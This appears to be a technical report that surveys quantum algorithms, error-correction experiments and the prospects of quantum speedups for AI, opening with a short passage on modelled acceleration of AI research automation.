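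Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and published estimates of efficiency to put the capability ratio at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the efficiency ratio at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). He then ran the model many times, drawing each input from its uncertainty distribution, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of the runs. The share was zero in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli notes that Cunningham and colleagues (2026) also distinguish capability from efficiency in a study of AI research automation, but measure the relationships more directly instead of deriving them from a model of tasks.

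The 49% figure is better evidence of how little researchers know about efficiency than of the odds of runaway progress. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could slow the loop no matter how many automated researchers a company has. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that experiment compute, data or a lack of new algorithms would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in that assessment, and its view of these limits changed several times during the investigation.

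## Mathematical results on what quantum computers can speed up

Quantum computers could make a new class of problems solvable, but the evidence for this is still mostly mathematical. Researchers compare how quickly the number of steps grows with problem size for a quantum method and for the best known classical one. They have good evidence of very large speedups for about two dozen types of problem, most of which involve hidden mathematical structure or quantum physics. These do not include the calculations that take up most of the computing time in AI. Quantum computers offer smaller speedups for some of those calculations, but at current speeds and prices these speedups would be worthwhile only for tasks far larger than any AI company runs.

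### Factoring

In 1993 the computer scientist Daniel Simon found a quantum algorithm that detects a certain hidden pattern exponentially faster than any classical algorithm. A leading conference rejected his paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Quantum Algorithms Conquer a New Kind of Problem* (2022). But Peter Shor, who sat on the conference's program committee, saw that he could adapt the idea to factoring.

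Shor's algorithm turns factoring into the task of finding how often a sequence repeats. To factor 21, the algorithm divides successive powers of 2 by 21 and keeps the remainders. They run 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1 and then repeat, so the period is six. Raising 2 to half the period gives 2³ = 8. The numbers on either side of 8 are 7 and 9, and the largest factors they share with 21 are 7 and 3, which are the prime factors of 21. If the method fails with one starting number, the program tries another.

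For a number hundreds of digits long, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer puts a huge range of exponents and their remainders into superposition. It then applies a quantum Fourier transform, which cancels the amplitudes except at values that reveal the period. The number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits.

The best known classical method, the general number field sieve, takes roughly

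exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps to factor a number N. The largest number that anyone has publicly factored with it has 829 bits (250 digits) and took about 2,700 core-years, as Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages*, report. By the formula, a 2,048-bit number, a common size in encryption, would take about 240 billion times as much work, or roughly 600 trillion core-years. If the number of quantum steps grows with the cube of the number of digits, the same increase in size would take only about 15 times as many steps.

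Nobody has proved that a fast classical method for factoring is impossible. The main evidence that none exists is that decades of searching have failed to find one, even though trillions of dollars of digital commerce depend on factoring being hard (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *Vast World of Quantum Advantage*). Classical methods have improved, and the number field sieve itself replaced a slower one. The sieve's step count grows more slowly than a true exponential, so Kammerlander and colleagues call Shor's speedup superpolynomial, meaning larger than any fixed power.

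Shor's algorithm gives a fully exponential speedup against elliptic-curve encryption, which relies on a related problem, the discrete logarithm. The number of steps in the best general classical attack is about the square root of the number of possible keys, or about 2¹²⁸ for a 256-bit curve.

### Simulating quantum systems

A quantum computer can represent n interacting two-state particles with n qubits, whereas an ordinary computer would store all 2ⁿ amplitudes. The quantum computer can then reproduce the particles' interactions in a series of small steps. Researchers widely expect this to help in chemistry and materials science.

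Classical methods can sometimes approximate a molecule's ground state, its state of lowest energy, quite well, but theorists believe that finding a ground state is hard in general, even for a quantum computer. Huang and colleagues describe an easier task, cooling a system until no small change would lower its energy. A quantum computer can do this efficiently, but a classical computer can't, provided that there is at least one problem only quantum computers can solve efficiently. Most theorists accept that assumption, usually written BPP ≠ BQP, but nobody has proved it.

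Predicting how a quantum system changes over time is usually harder for classical methods than predicting its ground state, so it is a more promising use for quantum computers.

### Grover's search and the need for structure

Lov Grover's algorithm finds the one item in a list that passes a test, even if the list has no pattern. With four items, each starts with an amplitude of ½, and so a probability of ¼. The algorithm flips the sign of the right item's amplitude, which gives ½, ½, ½ and −½, with an average of ¼. It then reflects every amplitude around that average, replacing each x with ½ − x. The right item's amplitude becomes 1 and the other three amplitudes become 0, so one round finds the item with certainty.

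In a long list of N items, each round adds about 2/√N to the right item's amplitude, so the quantum search takes on the order of √N rounds. For a million items, that is about 785 rounds, compared with an average of 500,000 look-ups for a classical search. As Aaronson notes on his blog, it is easy to prove that the number of look-ups in a classical search must grow in proportion to the length of the list.

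No quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better than Grover's at this task. For a broader set of problems without special structure, Microsoft (2020) reported a proof that the largest possible speedup is a fourth power, so a quantum computer needs at least about 1,000 look-ups to solve a problem that takes a classical computer a trillion. The previous limit, from 1998, was a sixth power.

These results cover the hardest inputs. In 2008 Aaronson raised a related question about typical inputs, which became known as the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Turturean (2026) answered it in November in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*. If a quantum algorithm queries its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, with degree at most 2T. Turturean proved that every such polynomial that isn't constant has a variable with influence of at least c × V^(5/2)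 ÷ d⁶, where V is the polynomial's variance, d is its degree and c is a fixed constant.

A classical computer can use this to imitate the quantum one. It reads the most influential bit, substitutes its value into the polynomial, and repeats. After a number of reads that grows as a fixed power of T, the polynomial is almost constant for most inputs, and the classical computer can estimate the quantum algorithm's answer.

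Swayne (2026) explains in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the theorem applies to yes-or-no questions about random inputs and limits only how often a computer must read its input, leaving open how long the rest of the calculation takes. It does not affect Shor's algorithm, which works on a repeating sequence that is far from random. But it confirms what researchers had suspected from three decades of work on algorithms. Very large speedups seem to need some global structure that makes the amplitudes add up on the right answer, a pattern that Aaronson, quoted in *Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth* (2026), calls a "law of conservation of weirdness."

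Turturean found the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with a research system that used an unreleased model from Anthropic, and the proof-checking software Lean verified the main theorem. Four other computer scientists worked through the argument for *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) proves the same result in a different way.

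### Linear equations, and speedups that disappeared

Many calculations in science and statistics require solving Ax = b, where A is a large table of known numbers, b is a list of known numbers and x is the list of unknowns. In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm for this, now known as HHL. For n equations, its running time grows roughly as log n × κ × s, where s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of A and κ, the condition number, measures how strongly small changes in b can affect x. A standard classical method takes roughly n × κ × s, so HHL replaces the factor n with log n, which is about 40 for a trillion equations.

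That comparison holds only under strict conditions, which Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, set out:

- The computer must be able to load b quickly.
- A must consist almost entirely of zeros.
- κ must grow very slowly as the number of equations increases.
- The user must want only a summary of x, such as a weighted average of some of its entries.

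HHL encodes x, the solution to a system of linear equations, in the amplitudes of a quantum state, and a measurement reveals very little about them. Reading out all the values in a system with a trillion unknowns would require repeating the calculation so many times that the advantage would vanish.

HHL itself has a strong theoretical basis, since its superpolynomial speedup follows from the assumption that BPP ≠ BQP. It inspired hundreds of algorithms for machine learning and optimization, many with claimed exponential speedups. From 2018 on, researchers found classical algorithms that matched some of these quantum algorithms.

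The best-known case is recommendation systems, which predict what a customer will like from other customers' ratings. The computer scientist Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm that removed the quantum algorithm's claimed exponential advantage. A few patterns of taste explain most ratings, and the quantum algorithm relied on those patterns being strong. Tang showed that patterns this strong also appear in small, well-chosen samples of the data, which an ordinary computer can analyze.

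An example from Huang and colleagues illustrates the method. Take two lists of a billion numbers, x and y, each scaled so that its squares add up to one. The aim is to estimate their inner product, the sum of all the products xᵢyᵢ. A quantum computer can do this quickly if it already holds both lists as amplitudes. A classical computer can pick a position i with probability xᵢ², record yᵢ ÷ xᵢ, and repeat. The average of the recorded values approaches

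Σ xᵢ² × (yᵢ ÷ xᵢ) = Σ xᵢyᵢ.

After m picks, the typical error is at most 1/√m regardless of the lists' length, so 10,000 picks typically give an answer within about 0.01. The classical computer needs its data in a form that lets it pick positions this way, but the quantum algorithms assumed equally convenient access.

If A is low-rank, meaning that a few patterns explain nearly all of it, a classical sampling method may be almost as good as HHL.

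### The list of problems with strong evidence

Kammerlander and colleagues, from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and several universities, have compiled the problems for which they see credible evidence of a more than quadratic speedup in computing time. They leave out quadratic speedups because these will probably be too small to make up for the overhead of early error-corrected machines. They also exclude savings in memory or communication, and results that depend on a hypothetical function nobody knows how to build.

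For about a dozen problems on the list, researchers can generate specific cases on which they expect a quantum computer to beat the best known classical methods. For about ten others, there is evidence that the quantum method scales better, but researchers have not yet found suitable hard cases.

| Type of problem | Specific hard cases known | Evidence for the method only |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden periods and symmetries | Factoring, discrete logarithms and five others | – |
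| Quantum simulation | How information spreads through a quantum system | Ground-state energy and four others |
| Patterns hidden in noisy data | Three problems, including finding communities in complex networks | – |
| Optimization | Fitting a polynomial through as many allowed points as possible | Some highly structured problems |
| Linear algebra | – | Linear systems, differential equations, vibrations and waves |
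| Topology | – | The Jones polynomial, which helps tell knots apart |

Seven of the entries with known hard cases belong to the same family as factoring. Linear systems are still only at the less advanced level, 17 years after the HHL algorithm. According to Quanta Magazine, for nearly three decades after Shor's discovery, researchers found dramatic speedups for only one narrow class of problems whose answers are easy to check. In 2022 they found a fundamentally different one.

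A quantum computer may not be useful for a problem on the list, because the speedup may apply only to certain inputs or may shrink as classical algorithms improve. Kammerlander and colleagues advise starting with a known speedup and looking for a practical problem that fits, because most real-world problems lack the necessary structure. Cryptanalysis is the exception, because nearly all the factoring problems that matter in it have the right form.

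### Why a quadratic speedup pays only above 10²⁶

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for the same money and time, today's superconducting quantum computers perform about 10¹³ times fewer operations than AI chips. They break this down into a factor of 10³ for slower operations, 10² for error correction, and 10⁸ for the number of operations that a dollar's worth of graphics chips performs in parallel.

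The figure comes from rental prices. An H100 chip performs up to 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and costs $2 to $4 an hour, so a dollar buys about 10¹⁸ operations. A 27-qubit IBM machine costs $1.60 a second. At two million operations a second, with error correction slowing it a hundredfold, a dollar buys about 10⁴ error-corrected operations, or 10⁵ if several qubits work at once.

Suppose a classical method takes N steps and a quantum one takes √N. The two break even when

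10¹³ × √N = N, so √N = 10¹³ and N = 10²⁶.

Below that size, the classical computer is cheaper. The same calculation for larger speedups gives the results below, shown with the cost of the task at 10¹⁸ operations per dollar.

| Quantum steps | Break-even size N | Cost of the task at that size |
|---|---|---|
| √N (quadratic speedup) | 10²⁶ | $100 million |
| Cube root of N | 3 × 10¹⁹ | about $30 |
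| Fourth root of N | 2 × 10¹⁷ | about 20 cents |
| log₂ N (exponential speedup) | 5 × 10¹⁴ | about 0.05 cents |

A quadratic speedup would save money only on a single task that costs more than $100 million on ordinary chips. It would also be slow, because the rounds of Grover's algorithm must run one after another, and 10¹³ of them would take about 16 years at 20,000 error-corrected operations a second. A speedup that cut the number of steps to even its cube root would lower the threshold to the cost of an ordinary computing job, which supports Kammerlander and colleagues' decision to leave out quadratic speedups.

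The estimate of 10¹³ is rough because it relies on the rental price of a small prototype, which is a poor guide to the cost of a mass-produced machine, and assumes that neither method has other fixed overheads. Every tenfold reduction in the slowdown would lower the break-even size for a quadratic speedup a hundredfold. But if the price-performance of AI chips continued to grow 1.49× a year for ten years while quantum computers stayed the same, the slowdown would become 54 times as large and the break-even size about 2,900 times as large.

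### What this means for deep learning

Matrix multiplication is the main work in a neural network. For two matrices with N rows and columns, the usual classical method takes about N³ steps, while a quantum method takes about N²/ε, where ε is the acceptable error. Even ignoring ε, a quantum computer that runs 10¹³ times slower than a classical one would break even only at 10¹³ rows. Meta's largest Llama 3 model uses matrices roughly 16,000 wide, which would have to be about 600 million times wider to reach that point. Gundlach and colleagues also modeled improving hardware, under a range of assumptions about how fast it improves. In almost every case, quantum computers gained an advantage in matrix multiplication only after 2050, if at all.

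Attention, the part of a language model that relates each piece of a text to every other piece, takes a number of steps proportional to N² for a text of N pieces. If only k other pieces matter to each one, a quantum method takes about N^1.5 × √k steps. With the same slowdown, the quantum method breaks even at a length of 10²⁶ × k pieces. Training datasets for language models contain around 10¹³ pieces, so a single text would have to be at least ten trillion times as long as such a dataset.

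Developers also search for good hyperparameters, settings such as the size of each adjustment during training. Grover's algorithm could in principle search these settings faster. Gundlach and colleagues find that this would be worthwhile only with about 10²⁴ settings, while the largest search they know of compared several hundred. Grover's algorithm also fails easily when the test it relies on gives random results, as a training run often does. In reinforcement learning, a similar search for the best action would be worthwhile only with more than 10²⁰ options.

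Organizing training data is a better prospect for a quantum speedup. Developers group similar items to remove duplicates and choose useful examples. A quantum algorithm called q-means can do the grouping in a time that barely depends on the number of items, but only if the data fall into clear groups and the computer can look them up quickly in superposition.

### Loading data and quantum memory

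That kind of look-up needs quantum random access memory, or QRAM, which nobody has built at a useful scale. If reading a database of N items into a quantum computer takes N steps, an algorithm that then runs in log N steps still takes about N steps in total.

The leading design, bucket-brigade QRAM, activates only a few components for each look-up. It still contains about N components, and correcting errors in all of them would take time proportional to N, which brings back the original problem. Without error correction, the components have to be extremely reliable. A Grover search of 10²⁶ items makes 10¹³ look-ups, so each component would have to fail less than once in 10¹³ operations. Current quantum operations fail between once in 1,000 and once in 100. HHL and many machine-learning algorithms make far fewer look-ups, so they could tolerate more errors.

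Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that these problems might limit some algorithms to about 2⁴⁰ (roughly a trillion) items. That is far below the 10²⁶ items needed for a quadratic speedup to be worthwhile. It is also below the 5 × 10¹⁴ needed for an exponential speedup, given how much slower quantum hardware is than classical hardware today, although faster quantum hardware could close that smaller gap.

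Gundlach and colleagues conclude that, without a breakthrough, quantum computers won't meaningfully affect deep learning for a decade or two. This is well supported for the methods they could analyze, but less so for quantum neural networks, which train adjustable quantum circuits directly. Those networks have mostly shown no advantage in careful tests, but researchers can simulate only small ones, and useful versions might emerge through experiment, as much of modern AI did. Gundlach and colleagues also note that progress in graphics chips may stall in the 2030s, and that quantum computers built from particles of light could be much faster than superconducting ones.

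### The case for AI with quantum resources

Maria Spiropulu, a physicist, and Hartmut Neven, who works at Google Quantum AI, are much more optimistic in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026). They expect AI systems with access to quantum computers to do things that no purely classical AI can do.

Spiropulu and Neven's simplest example is factoring. They estimate that a classical supercomputer would take trillions of years to factor a 2,048-bit number. The sieve formula gives an estimate closer to 60 million years for a machine with ten million cores, which is still far too long to be practical. Training larger neural networks has not produced a fast factoring method, but an AI system with access to a large quantum computer could have it do the factoring.

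They also expect better solutions to optimization problems, such as scheduling or design. This is less convincing as a general claim, because the known speedup for many of these problems is quadratic and would have to overcome the same slowdown as Grover's search. A few special cases may have exponential speedups.

Spiropulu and Neven's strongest argument concerns training data. An AI model of molecules can only be as accurate as its training examples, and classical calculations are unreliable when electrons interact strongly. A quantum computer could calculate accurate examples for a classical model to learn from. Spiropulu and Neven suggest using this method to find the shapes of proteins bound to other molecules, or to model the fuel in a fusion reactor just before it ignites, where experiments last billionths of a second or less.

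This route avoids much of the data-loading problem. The description of a molecule is short, the quantum computer does the difficult calculation internally, and the output can be a few numbers. It would not make AI training cheaper, so it does not contradict Gundlach and colleagues. Any gain would be in chemistry and physics, and would depend on how many accurate examples a quantum computer could produce at a reasonable price.

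A 2022 paper in *Science* proved that a quantum computer can learn certain properties of a quantum system from exponentially fewer examples if it processes the quantum states directly instead of measuring each one first. Gundlach and colleagues accept this result but doubt that it carries over to language or images, which are not quantum data.

### The April 2026 proof of a memory advantage

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case so far for quantum machine learning on ordinary data. It proves that a small quantum computer can perform three common tasks with exponentially less memory than a classical one: solving linear systems, sorting items into two classes, and reducing complicated data to a few important features.

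Quantum oracle sketching processes a dataset without storing it. Suppose a table has N entries, each 0 or 1, and the algorithm needs to flip the sign of the amplitudes that correspond to the 1s. The computer receives random entries one at a time. Whenever it receives a 1, it shifts the phase of the matching amplitude by a small angle, πN/M, where M is the total number of samples, and then discards the entry. Each entry turns up about M/N times, so the shifts for each 1 add up to about π, which flips the sign.

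Because sampling is random, the result has an error of about N/M. An algorithm that consults the table Q times with a total error of ε therefore needs about NQ²/ε samples. With a million entries and an error of 1%, one consultation takes roughly 100 million samples and ten take 10 billion.

The advantage depends on which resource one compares. The results below are for a linear system with N unknowns and omit slowly growing factors.

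| | Small quantum computer | Classical computer with memory up to N^0.99 | Classical computer with memory of about N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A fixed power of log N | Up to N^0.99 | About N |
| Samples, fixed data | About N | About N are not enough | About N |
| Samples, changing data | About N | More than any fixed power of N | About N |
| Time | About N | Far longer with the best known methods | About N, and possibly faster in practice |

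Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the point in the last column. A classical computer that can store the whole dataset takes about as long as the quantum one, and may finish sooner because its operations are faster. They proved a saving in memory, which becomes a saving in samples or time only if the classical computer has too little memory.

The classical limit comes from counting information. In the hard cases, each useful fact is spread over a block of about N samples. A computer with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits from one block to the next, so after M samples it has gained at most about S × M/N useful bits. If the task requires Q_C bits, then S must be at least NQ_C/M. Substituting the quantum computer's sample count, M = NQ², gives

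S ≥ Q_C/Q².

If the quantum algorithm has only a quadratic advantage in queries, Q_C is about Q² and the memory advantage disappears. So this result also relies on problems with a more than quadratic speedup. The proof uses one that a quantum computer can solve with a fixed number of queries, while a classical computer needs nearly N.

This argument does not depend on BPP ≠ BQP or any other unproven assumption about computing, so no cleverer algorithm can remove the advantage the way Tang's did for recommendation systems. But it holds only if the data arrive as random samples with little repetition, most entries are zero, and small errors do not greatly change the answer. In classification, the items must also not lie too close to the boundary between the two classes.

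The proof of the classical limit also uses specially constructed data. Zhao and colleagues correctly note that any classical method that works on all suitable data must also work on these cases, but a company with a particular dataset needs only a method that works on it.

They tested their method in simulations on real data, including movie reviews and measurements of gene activity in single cells. For the same accuracy, it needed fewer than 60 logical qubits and four to six orders of magnitude less memory than the classical methods they tried. They predicted the quantum results from theory, without running or fully simulating the quantum circuits. They left comparisons with methods designed for each dataset to later work. The movie reviews fit easily in a laptop's memory, so that test illustrates the size of the saving but doesn't show that it is needed.

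Zhao told reporters that about 300 logical qubits would outperform a classical machine made of all the atoms in the visible universe, according to Rambler's *Теоретики доказали преимущества квантовых компьютеров в системах ИИ*. The comparison holds only for memory. To exceed that machine's memory, the dataset would need more entries than there are atoms in the visible universe, and the quantum computer would have to process at least one sample for almost every entry. At a billion samples a second, it would not come close to finishing in the lifetime of the universe.

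*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) examines what the method would require of a real machine. The quantum state has to stay intact until all the samples have arrived. Each sample also has to control the calculation as it runs, but today's quantum cloud services mostly accept a finished program and return the results. A single small phase rotation can require many basic operations, because the machine has to pick out one entry among all those in superposition.

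Markidis built a version that fits current services. An ordinary computer first processes the samples and compiles them into a circuit. This worked with relatively few samples in a test that matched DNA sequences, but the circuits were still too long for today's quantum computers. This version also loses the proven advantage, because the ordinary computer has to store a summary of the data and the finished circuit.

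The memory saving would matter most where data arrive faster than anyone can store them. Vedran Dunjko of Leiden University suggested a possible first use at the Large Hadron Collider, which discards most of the data it produces. He cautioned that many AI tasks would stay in ordinary data centers.

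## Laboratory experiments on quantum computers

Most of the speedups in the previous section assume a quantum computer that can run for a very long time with almost no errors. Two kinds of experiment test whether anyone can build one. One kind tests error correction, usually by storing a logical qubit and counting how often the machine loses its data. The other runs a task that ordinary computers supposedly can't finish in practical time, even if the answer is useless.

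Troyer, Nayak and Martinis (2026), in *Scalable logical qubits*, estimate that useful quantum computing starts at a little over 100 logical qubits with error rates around 10⁻¹⁰. Large-scale chemistry and codebreaking would need more than 1,000 logical qubits and error rates of 10⁻¹⁵ or better. The most reliable logical qubit in the experiments below has an error rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁶, and its machine has room for only one logical qubit.

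### Code distance and the error threshold

The simplest error-correcting code stores three copies of a bit and takes a majority vote. Adding more copies makes the vote more reliable only if each copy has less than a 50% chance of flipping. If that chance is 1%, the vote fails about 0.03% of the time with three copies and about 0.001% with five. If it is 60%, the failure rate rises from about 65% with three copies to 68% with five.

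Quantum codes have a similar threshold. A code's distance, d, is the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can change the stored data without detection. A code with an odd distance can correct any (d − 1)/2 errors, so distances of 3, 5 and 7 correct one, two and three. It takes at least (d + 1)/2 errors to defeat the code, which gives the approximate rule

logical error rate ∝ (p/p_thr)^((d+1)/2),

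where p is the physical error rate and p_thr is the threshold. Raising the distance by two divides the logical error rate by p_thr/p, which researchers call the suppression factor. Above the threshold, adding qubits makes the logical qubit worse, as *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) explains.

In *Quantum computing 40 years later* (2021), the physicist John Preskill uses the surface code, which arranges qubits in a grid, to show why a threshold exists. The stored data change only if the real errors and the machine's mistaken corrections together form an unbroken path across the grid, which needs at least d links. The decoder, the program that infers which errors occurred, looks for the explanation with the fewest errors, so at least half the links in such a path must be real errors.

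If each qubit has an error with probability ε, a particular path of length ℓ therefore has a probability of at most 2^ℓ × ε^(ℓ/2), because there are at most 2^ℓ ways to choose which links are real errors. A path can continue in three directions at each step, so there are at most d × 3^ℓ paths. Multiplying these and adding up all lengths from d upward gives

chance of a logical error ≤ d × Σ (36ε)^(ℓ/2).

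If ε is below 1/36, or about 2.8%, the probability of each path falls faster with length than the number of paths grows, so the sum shrinks exponentially as d grows. The true threshold in this simplified setting is higher. Real machines also make mistakes while checking for errors, and their threshold for errors in each gate (a basic operation on one or two qubits) is only around 0.1 to 1%, according to *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind, 2025).

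### Google's Willow

In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024) ran surface codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 on Willow, a chip with 105 superconducting qubits. The logical error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 each time the distance increased by two. No quantum processor had definitively shown this rate of improvement from larger codes before 2024. The distance-7 code used 101 qubits and had a logical error rate of 0.143% per cycle of error checks. Its logical qubit kept its data for 291 microseconds on average, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip.

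Google decoded the distance-7 results after the experiment, but a long calculation needs corrections while it runs, and Willow-type hardware completes a cycle every 1.1 microseconds. On a separate 72-qubit chip, a faster decoder kept up with a distance-5 code for up to a million cycles, but its error rate was 0.35%, compared with 0.27% for slower decoding of the same data.

### Quantinuum's Helios

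Helios, a quantum computer built by Quantinuum, uses 98 barium ions (electrically charged atoms) as qubits. It can move the ions so that any two can interact directly. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) tested Helios with the color code, a relative of the surface code. Each run stored a logical qubit for 20 rounds of error checks.

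| Distance | Physical qubits | Runs | Failures | Errors per million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 550 |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 38 |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 |

The fitted suppression factor is 12, with an uncertainty range of about 10 to 15. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* compares the distance-7 result with 772 errors per million for Willow in similar tests, a 2025 figure that Google reached after further tuning.

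Three failures are statistically compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 15 errors per million. Even the top of that range is about 50 times lower than Willow's rate, and Quantinuum's detailed simulation of the machine, with far more runs, gave 2.6 per million. The preprint has not yet been peer-reviewed.

Part of the improvement came from dealing with leakage. Each ion stores data in two of its energy levels but can slip into six others, where it causes errors in any ion it interacts with. Quantinuum used laser pulses to push leaked ions back, which reduced leakage 6.5-fold. At distance 5, this made the logical error rate eight times lower than with other countermeasures alone.

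A second Helios experiment used a more compact code. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) reports that the code's error rate fell 4.52-fold when its distance rose from 3 to 6, to roughly 46 per million for each logical qubit. The larger code holds two logical qubits in 20 physical ones, not counting those that perform the checks. The color code needs 19 for one logical qubit with a similar error rate. However, the experiment tested only one of the ways a qubit can lose its data.

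Helios makes fewer errors per round than Willow but is far slower. It spends about 2 milliseconds cooling its ions with lasers before each batch of operations, and a round needs several batches. Willow could complete about 1,800 rounds in the time of one cooling step. A calculation that needed a billion rounds would take about 18 minutes at Willow's speed and at least 23 days at Helios's.

### The distance needed for one error in a trillion

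The published suppression factors give a rough estimate of how large a logical qubit would have to be. Willow would need to reduce its 2024 error rate from 1.43 × 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹², a factor of 1.43 billion. At 2.14 per step, that takes

ln(1.43 × 10⁹) ÷ ln 2.14 ≈ 27.7,

or 28 steps. Each step adds two to the distance, so the code would need a distance of 7 + 56 = 63. A surface code uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits, which comes to 7,937. Helios would need seven steps, for a distance of 21. Its version of the color code uses (3d² − 1)/2 physical qubits, or 661.

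| Target error rate per round | Willow (2024): distance | Physical qubits | Helios: distance | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 27 | 1,457 | 9 | 121 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 51 | 5,201 | 17 | 433 |
| 10⁻¹² | 63 | 7,937 | 21 | 661 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 81 | 13,121 | 25 | 937 |

Better hardware reduces these numbers quickly. If Google halved Willow's physical error rate, the suppression factor would double to about 4.3, and a distance of 33 with 2,177 qubits would be enough to reach an error rate of one in a trillion.

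Quantinuum estimates that 100 logical qubits would take about 30,000 physical qubits with trapped ions and 900,000 with a competing superconducting system, according to Live Science. The calculation above gives about 66,000 and 790,000 for one error in a trillion, so Quantinuum's figure for its own technology probably assumes a less demanding error target or a more compact code.

All these numbers depend on errors continuing to fall at the same rate as codes grow, but Google has already found a limit. Google Quantum AI and collaborators ran a simpler code, which protects against only one type of error at a time, at distances up to 29, and the error rate stopped falling near 10⁻¹⁰. About once an hour, or every three billion cycles, a burst of errors affected around 30 neighboring qubits at once, and Google did not know why. A calculation of a trillion cycles would have more than 300 such bursts.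 The new limit may be fixable, since an earlier generation of chips had a similar one near 10⁻⁶, which Google removed by redesigning part of the circuit.

Nobody knows whether Helios has such a floor. Its distance-7 runs covered 580,000 rounds, far too few to reveal an event that occurs once in several billion rounds.

### From storing data to computing

A useful machine must also operate on its logical qubits. Lavasani and colleagues ran random sequences of up to 209 operations on pairs of logical qubits. The error rate per operation was about 950 per million on unprotected physical qubits, 700 at distance 3 and 70 at distance 5. Error correction at distance 5 cut the error rate by more than a factor of ten, but the rate was still about 70 million times as high as one error in a trillion operations. Helios has too few qubits to repeat the test at distance 7.

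These were all Clifford operations, a limited set that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. A quantum computer needs at least one other kind to gain an exponential advantage, usually the T gate. With codes like this one, the machine performs T gates by preparing separate, high-quality "magic states" and then using them up. It also has to decode errors in real time to determine its next step. Lavasani and colleagues name a full circuit with T gates and real-time decoding as the natural next step.

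### Random circuits and correlators

The best-known task for comparing quantum and classical machines is random circuit sampling. The quantum computer applies randomly chosen gates to its qubits and measures them, which produces a string of 0s and 1s. Some strings are more likely than others, and the task is to generate strings with the correct probabilities. In December 2024 Google said that its Willow chip had completed such a task in under five minutes and that one of the fastest supercomputers would need 10²⁵ years.

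Google's 2019 claim about its Sycamore processor is a reason to be careful with such estimates. The company said that a supercomputer would take 10,000 years to match what Sycamore had done in 200 seconds. Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, cite later work in which 1,432 graphics chips did the sampling seven times as fast as Sycamore. Ordinary computers went from an estimated 1.6 billion times slower to seven times faster, a change by a factor of about 10¹⁰. Willow's claimed lead is a factor of about 10³⁰, so another change of that size would not erase it. But the estimate still assumes a particular classical method, and nobody can directly check the output of a circuit that no ordinary computer can simulate.

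In 2025 Google reported a 65-qubit experiment whose numerical result another quantum computer could check. The machine runs a sequence of gates, disturbs one qubit, runs the sequence backward, and measures how the disturbance has spread. Physicists call the measured quantity an out-of-time-order correlator. Google used a higher-order version, which repeats the reversal so that the different ways the disturbance can spread interfere with one another. Google reported a runtime of 2.1 hours and estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need 3.2 years, about 13,000 times as long.

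At the pace of Moore's law, a 13,000-fold gain takes about 27 years. That is a large lead on this one task, but a new classical algorithm could erase it much more easily than Willow's lead in random circuit sampling. *QSim-Arena* (Xu, Wang and Zhao, 2026) lists several similar claims that better classical methods have since narrowed. Two came from experiments on 127 superconducting qubits and on up to 567 qubits in a quantum annealer, a more specialized kind of machine. In a third case, a classical method matched measurements from a 56-qubit ion processor within its estimated errors. The paper lists no such classical result for the correlator experiment.

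### IBM's circuit and the 37-minute reply

In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), Martiel, Chung and colleagues at IBM and the University of Chicago tried to make sampling easier to trust. They began with a circuit of Clifford gates, which ordinary computers can simulate. This let them measure the circuit's fidelity, or how closely the machine's state matched the ideal one (1 is a perfect match). They then added T gates, which make the circuit hard to simulate, in places where the gates would not disturb the error checks.

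On IBM's hardware, a T gate only changes how the control system tracks a qubit's phase, so it should add no noise. The harder circuit should therefore have almost the same fidelity as the easier one. The researchers estimated that the T gates could lower the fidelity by at most about 0.01. This argument depends on assumptions about the device, but they are weaker than those earlier methods need.

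The first version of the experiment did not stay out of classical reach for long, and IBM replaced it with a revised one.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Qubits in the calculation | 70, in a line | 64, in a ring |
| Physical qubits | 97 | 76 |
| Layers of two-qubit gates | 70 | 73 |
| T gates | 468 | 314 |
| Usable samples and runtime | 2,051 in 16.1 minutes | 1,389 in 14.5 minutes |
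| Fidelity | at least 0.284 | at least 0.349 |
| Classical reply | 37.3 minutes on 256 H100 chips | out of reach of the same method |

Manabe and colleagues noticed that the qubits in the first circuit formed an open line, so a program could start at one end and work along it instead of following all 70 qubits forward in time. The largest array it had to hold then had 2³⁵ entries rather than 2⁷⁰, small enough to fit in the memory of eight H100s. The amount of computation did not depend on the number of T gates.

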